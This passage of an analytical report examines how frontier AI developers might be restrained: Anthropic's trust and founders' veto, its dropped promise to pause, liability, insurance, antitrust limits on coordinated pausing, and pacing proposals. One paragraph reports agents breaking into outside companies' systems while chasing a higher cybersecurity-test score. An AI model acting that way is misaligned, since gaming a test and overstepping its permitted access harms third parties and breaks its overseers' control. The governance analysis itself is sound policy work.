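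Whether the founders need the employees' support depends on how the shareholders' votes are counted. If the founders' special share counts as it does in general votes, the seven founders already have the majority they need. But Tallarita and Mowshowitz both describe an alliance of founders and employees, which suggests that the founders would need more votes than their own. They could probably get them from people whose wealth depended on the release.

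Requiring unanimity protects the trust, because any one founder can block its abolition. If each founder were 80% likely to agree to abolish it, and they decided independently, all seven would agree only about 21% of the time. However, these seven have worked together for years, two of them are siblings, and each has a fortune in the company's shares, so they are likely to agree more often than that.

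The founders' veto seems to be a recent change. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" rules that let a supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter, writing before the share sale, call these rules a "kill switch" for investors. Under the rule NPR describes, outside investors can't alter the trust this way without the founders' agreement. That makes the trust safer from impatient shareholders, but it doesn't protect the trust from the founders, who also run the company it is supposed to check.

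In its defence, Anthropic says the trust is an experiment and that it would be reckless to make an untried design impossible to correct. It expects most decisions to serve both the public and shareholders, so the trust is meant for rare, extreme cases. For example, the trust can choose directors who reward managers for checking new models for catastrophic risks rather than for being first to market. When OpenAI's crisis broke, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. The company said no, *Time* reported. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL.

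Fried and Reiter give the best argument for being able to overrule such guardians. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and a fall of billions in Unilever's market value followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream, so the board's decision ended up securing the sales it had opposed. Fried and Reiter see a similar failure at OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for caution left after the board's defeat.

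Trustees can be foolish, but shareholders could use an off switch against wise trustees too. A trust that correctly held back a dangerous model would cost shareholders as much as one that held back a safe model, and the shareholders might not learn which it was until too late. Fried and Reiter expect the switch to deter trustees from doing too much, but it may equally deter them from holding back a dangerous model, which is what they are there to do.

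Tallarita's broader criticism applies to any company structure. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws lessons from OpenAI's then-recent crisis. Board Agenda (2023) quotes his conclusion that innovations in corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". Even a perfect trust would govern only Anthropic, and if Anthropic held back a model, customers could buy a similar one from another company.

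### The promise to pause

A written safety policy can be much more specific than a trust. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready. Employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound them the way the mast bound Ulysses as he sailed past the sirens.

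Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026, before the promise had led to any publicly known pause. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the hardest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic promises to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals. It still says it would delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Companies in a close race seldom have such a lead, and Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had one.

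In the policy, Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Test results had also been too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought no company could provide some of the strongest security measures alone.

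The argument against pausing alone is again that other labs would do the work instead, and Gan's model of racing labs gives it some support. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it made the promise anyway. It says it had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and it is reasonable to change a plan when the hope behind it fails. However, a company that dropped a promise because keeping it had become too expensive would probably give the same reasons. Anthropic was also a much bigger business by 2026, so a pause would have cost it far more than in 2023.

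Ambiguous tests are a better reason to rewrite the thresholds than to abandon the pause. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could pause until it can. That would be extremely costly if the tests stayed ambiguous for years, which is presumably why Anthropic didn't choose it.

Changing the policy was far easier than changing the trust would have been. Anthropic's board can revise the policy after consulting the trustees, without anyone else's consent. In February the trust had only just gained the right to elect four directors, and its appointees didn't yet outnumber the others. The trust lasts longer than a policy, but its terms don't specify when the company must stop. Anthropic could strengthen the combination by putting a few specific conditions for a pause into its charter, where the board alone couldn't remove them.

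### Which structures have faced a costly decision?

OpenAI's nonprofit board is the only one of these AI structures that has openly fought its own company, and it lost within days. Its legal powers worked as written, but it lost because the company's employees could leave together and a funder was ready to hire them.

Anthropic has made costly decisions, such as refusing some military uses of its models. Its public benefit status probably made that refusal easier to defend to investors, though directors of ordinary companies can also turn down a customer to protect the firm's reputation. No public evidence suggests that the trust forced the decision on unwilling managers, so the refusal is better evidence of the managers' priorities than of the trust's influence.

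The trust has not yet been tested in public. The trustees and managers may have agreed on everything important, or the trustees may have won concessions in private or avoided fights they expected to lose. The trust would face a real test if its directors tried to hold back Anthropic's best model for several months while the founders and most of the staff wanted to release it. Amazon and Google have no votes in such a dispute, just as Microsoft had none at OpenAI, but Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing.

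## Liability, insurance, law and agreements to slow down

A trust or a cautious board can restrain only its own company. Liability, insurance and binding rules also affect that company's rivals, and they change what a developer gains by going ahead.

### Making the developer pay

Suppose a $30 million safety test would cut the chance that a model causes $10 billion of damage from 1% to 0.5%. The test prevents $50 million of expected damage, so it is worth running. A developer that must pay for all of the damage has a reason to run the test, but one that pays for none of it saves money by skipping it. When the developer is liable, a regulator doesn't need to know which test to require, because the developer knows the model best and can work that out.

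This works less well when victims can't prove what harmed them. If courts make the developer pay in only half of such cases, the test saves it $25 million but costs $30 million. If criminals steal a hospital's records, the hospital may never learn which model helped them, and the developer can argue that the criminals are to blame.

Liability also fails to deter the largest harms. A company may release a model that could do more damage than the company could pay for, because its owners ignore any damage beyond what the company is worth. If the damage included killing everyone, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit.

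As a partial remedy, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an accident could easily have been far worse. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 0.01% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The disaster accounts for $1 billion of expected harm. To make the developer account for that harm before the release, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident. Some developers could pay this, but the court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that didn't happen.

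The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 was an accident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable group of agents, just as misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. Ordinary compensation would have cost OpenAI very little, so liability alone gave it little reason to change.

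### What an insurer could do

Insurance can make a developer less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer buys $100 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, for a premium of $1 billion. If the insurer can see that a precaution halves the risk, it can cut the premium to $500 million, and the developer has reason to spend up to $500 million a year on the precaution. If the insurer can't see this, the premium stays the same, and the developer has less reason to be careful than before it bought the policy.

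Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. They can inspect a company, base its premium on its own risk, leave it to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or settled for superficial checks.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because customers already punish many product faults. Frontier AI has several of the problems that an insurer might correct. Developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, they are racing for market share, and their founders may be overconfident. Safety research costs a lot up front and helps competitors, so each company has reason to do too little of it.

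The market probably won't fix this by itself, since ordinary insurance policies tend to exclude catastrophes. Trout therefore proposes a law that would make the major developers insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The law would forbid developers from insuring themselves through companies they own. American nuclear operators already share costs in a similar way. After a large accident at one plant, all of them have to contribute, up to about $16 billion in total, so each has a reason to worry about the others' safety.

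Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from a mandate, although it did not fund the research. Setting a price is the harder problem, because insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes to calculate from, and an insurer that charges too little encourages the risk it was supposed to restrain. An insurer also has no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay the claim. Insurance would still help if the precautions against a $100 billion disaster also made extinction less likely. That seems likely for better security, but less so for detecting a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

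### Rules that bind everyone

A hypothetical developer would lose $2 billion if it alone delayed a release for three months of extra testing, because customers would go to its rivals, but only $300 million if every rival had to delay too. If it values the extra safety at $500 million, it has reason to ask for a law requiring the delay and to refuse to delay until the law passes. A company that lobbies for a rule it doesn't yet follow may therefore be sincere.

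A penalty has to be large enough to affect a developer's decisions. California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The European Union can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, which would be up to about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace.

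A government can also block a model directly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration issued these orders with few published rules. A developer has less reason to spend money on compliance when it can't tell what would satisfy the government.

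### The call for pacing

The Hugging Face incident made company leaders more willing to talk about slowing AI development. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at several AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days earlier, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

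That month Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

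Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down but makes later promises easier to believe, because rivals are more likely to wait if someone they trust can tell them that Anthropic is waiting. The third step has barely begun. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but he also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports. China may be reluctant to slow down alongside a country that is trying to hold it back.

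In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. No lab paused, and Musk had incorporated xAI that same month.

### What the promises require

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

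None of the four layers limits the pace of development. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks thought it showed companies taking responsibility.

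The board committee could still be useful. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the committee heard such warnings directly, its members would find it harder to say later that they hadn't known.

Amodei's November essay went further, proposing five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The speed limit is the most specific proposal. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

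Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready.

| Measure | Who has agreed to it | What it requires | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Access like an employee's for outside evaluators | The evaluators |
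| White House Accord | Six companies | Controls, internal checks, an outside audit and a board committee | Each company's auditor and board |
| Short waiting period | Anthropic | No use of a new frontier model in capability research for 14 days | Anthropic, and probably its embedded evaluators |
| Proposed law | Nobody yet | The same kind of wait for all frontier developers, perhaps 60 to 90 days | Auditors, evaluators and a government agency |

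### What competition law may prevent

Developers could also agree to slow down without a law requiring it, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. They could treat an agreement to hold back new models this way even if developers said its purpose was safety, because it could let them keep charging full price for old models.

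*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett) describes four ways to organise a pause, all of which require developers to stop work on models that fail tests for dangerous abilities. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how the legal risk varies.

| How the pause works | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | Any of them can carry on |
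| Developers agree to pause together | High | A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but real | One company's failed test still stops the others' work |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also prove that the companies have an agreement. Safety might not be a valid defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years in court testing that, especially since the company could have to pay triple damages if it lost.

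In September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

The response to Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One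 expert said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

A broad antitrust exemption would be dangerous, as critics say, and developers may not need one for much of their safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Official guidance could make companies more comfortable about running joint tests or sharing information about dangers. A firm promise to slow down together is much riskier, and a law requiring a slowdown would be better than an exemption. It would bind developers that didn't want to join, and companies wouldn't have to negotiate with one another about how much to sell.

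### Should companies set their own pace?

Karpf objects that an industry can't police itself. That is a good reason to want a government agency to set the waiting period, as Amodei now proposes, but it does little to justify a company going at full speed until one does. Anthropic needs public authority to limit what other people build, but it can be more careful with its own models without anyone's permission.

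Karpf's other suspicion, that pacing suits Anthropic's business, has some support. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company near the front could therefore keep its lead while everyone slows down. Audits and evaluators would also be harder on a small developer than on one with thousands of employees.

The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. The leader would have to wait, while a rival that was catching up could use its new model at once. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose much of its advantage during a 90-day wait. At least one of his proposals would therefore hurt Anthropic whenever it was ahead, though this doesn't prove that his motives are pure.

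Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. If AI passes beyond human control after six more generations, humanity would gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because the older model can continue the research during the wait. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the older one needs 14 days to do what the new one could do in a little over nine. A 14-day wait therefore delays research by less than five days per generation, or 28 days over six generations. A 90-day wait would delay it by 30 days per generation. The delay grows as models become more useful. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 14-day wait would delay it by nearly 13 days.

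Amodei adopted a wait of 14 days, although he recommended 60 to 90. He says that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between the two figures as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That's plausible, since rivals could pull ahead if only Anthropic waited longer.

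Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI carried on, superintelligence might still arrive later, because the two companies may have been pushing each other to go faster. A leading company's decision to give up its best product would also be a warning that governments could hardly ignore, though nobody knows whether they would act on it.

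### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June, Amodei said the government should have the power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

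A bill can give the government the power to block models but set a burden of proof that the government can rarely meet. Suppose the government must show that a catastrophe is imminent, and evaluators think a model has a 5% chance of causing one within two years. Few people would accept that risk in an aircraft, but a court might not call it imminent. The developer would also have much of the evidence the government needed.

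There are innocent explanations. A company may ask for less than it wants to win votes. A strict test also protects developers from officials who want to punish them, and Anthropic had reason to fear this after its dispute with the Trump administration. Lawmakers also need advice from people who understand frontier models. But a company that writes the first draft chooses the definitions, and its rivals, state governments and the public have to find the problems afterwards. In this case, they saw the text only because it leaked.

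Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted an agency that could lengthen the waiting period. This is closer to what the critics wanted, and is some evidence that publicity can correct a company's self-serving draft. Congress hasn't yet received a final text, so it isn't clear how much has changed.

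### Did anything slow down?

Anthropic's training delay is the clearest sacrifice so far. The company says it moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, but its later restrictions on Astra left most of the affected chips in use for other models.

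AI companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. The previous record was 169, by GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September. The record therefore rose by five points in ten weeks. At the pace since September 2024, about 14 points a year, it would have risen by two or three.

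That is good evidence that the public frontier hadn't slowed by November, but much weaker evidence that the promises had no effect. Developers had probably done most of the work on the November models before they promised anything, and delaying a training run from November to January affects a model that customers might not see until well into 2027.

The delay may be hard to see even then. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is worth only 1.6 points, and one unusually good model could hide that. The comparison gets harder as AI helps more with research. If that help would have sped progress up to 28 points a year and pacing held it to 24, the index would show a sharp acceleration even though pacing had worked. A slowdown could also be misleading, because it might come from a chip shortage or from companies keeping their best models private while research continued at full speed.

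Developers' plans would be more useful evidence of a slowdown than test scores. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off a training run due to start that month, but outsiders had no previously published schedule to check this against. If developers gave evaluators the planned dates of their training runs and the share of computing power meant for capability research in advance, the evaluators could later report which plans had changed and by how much.
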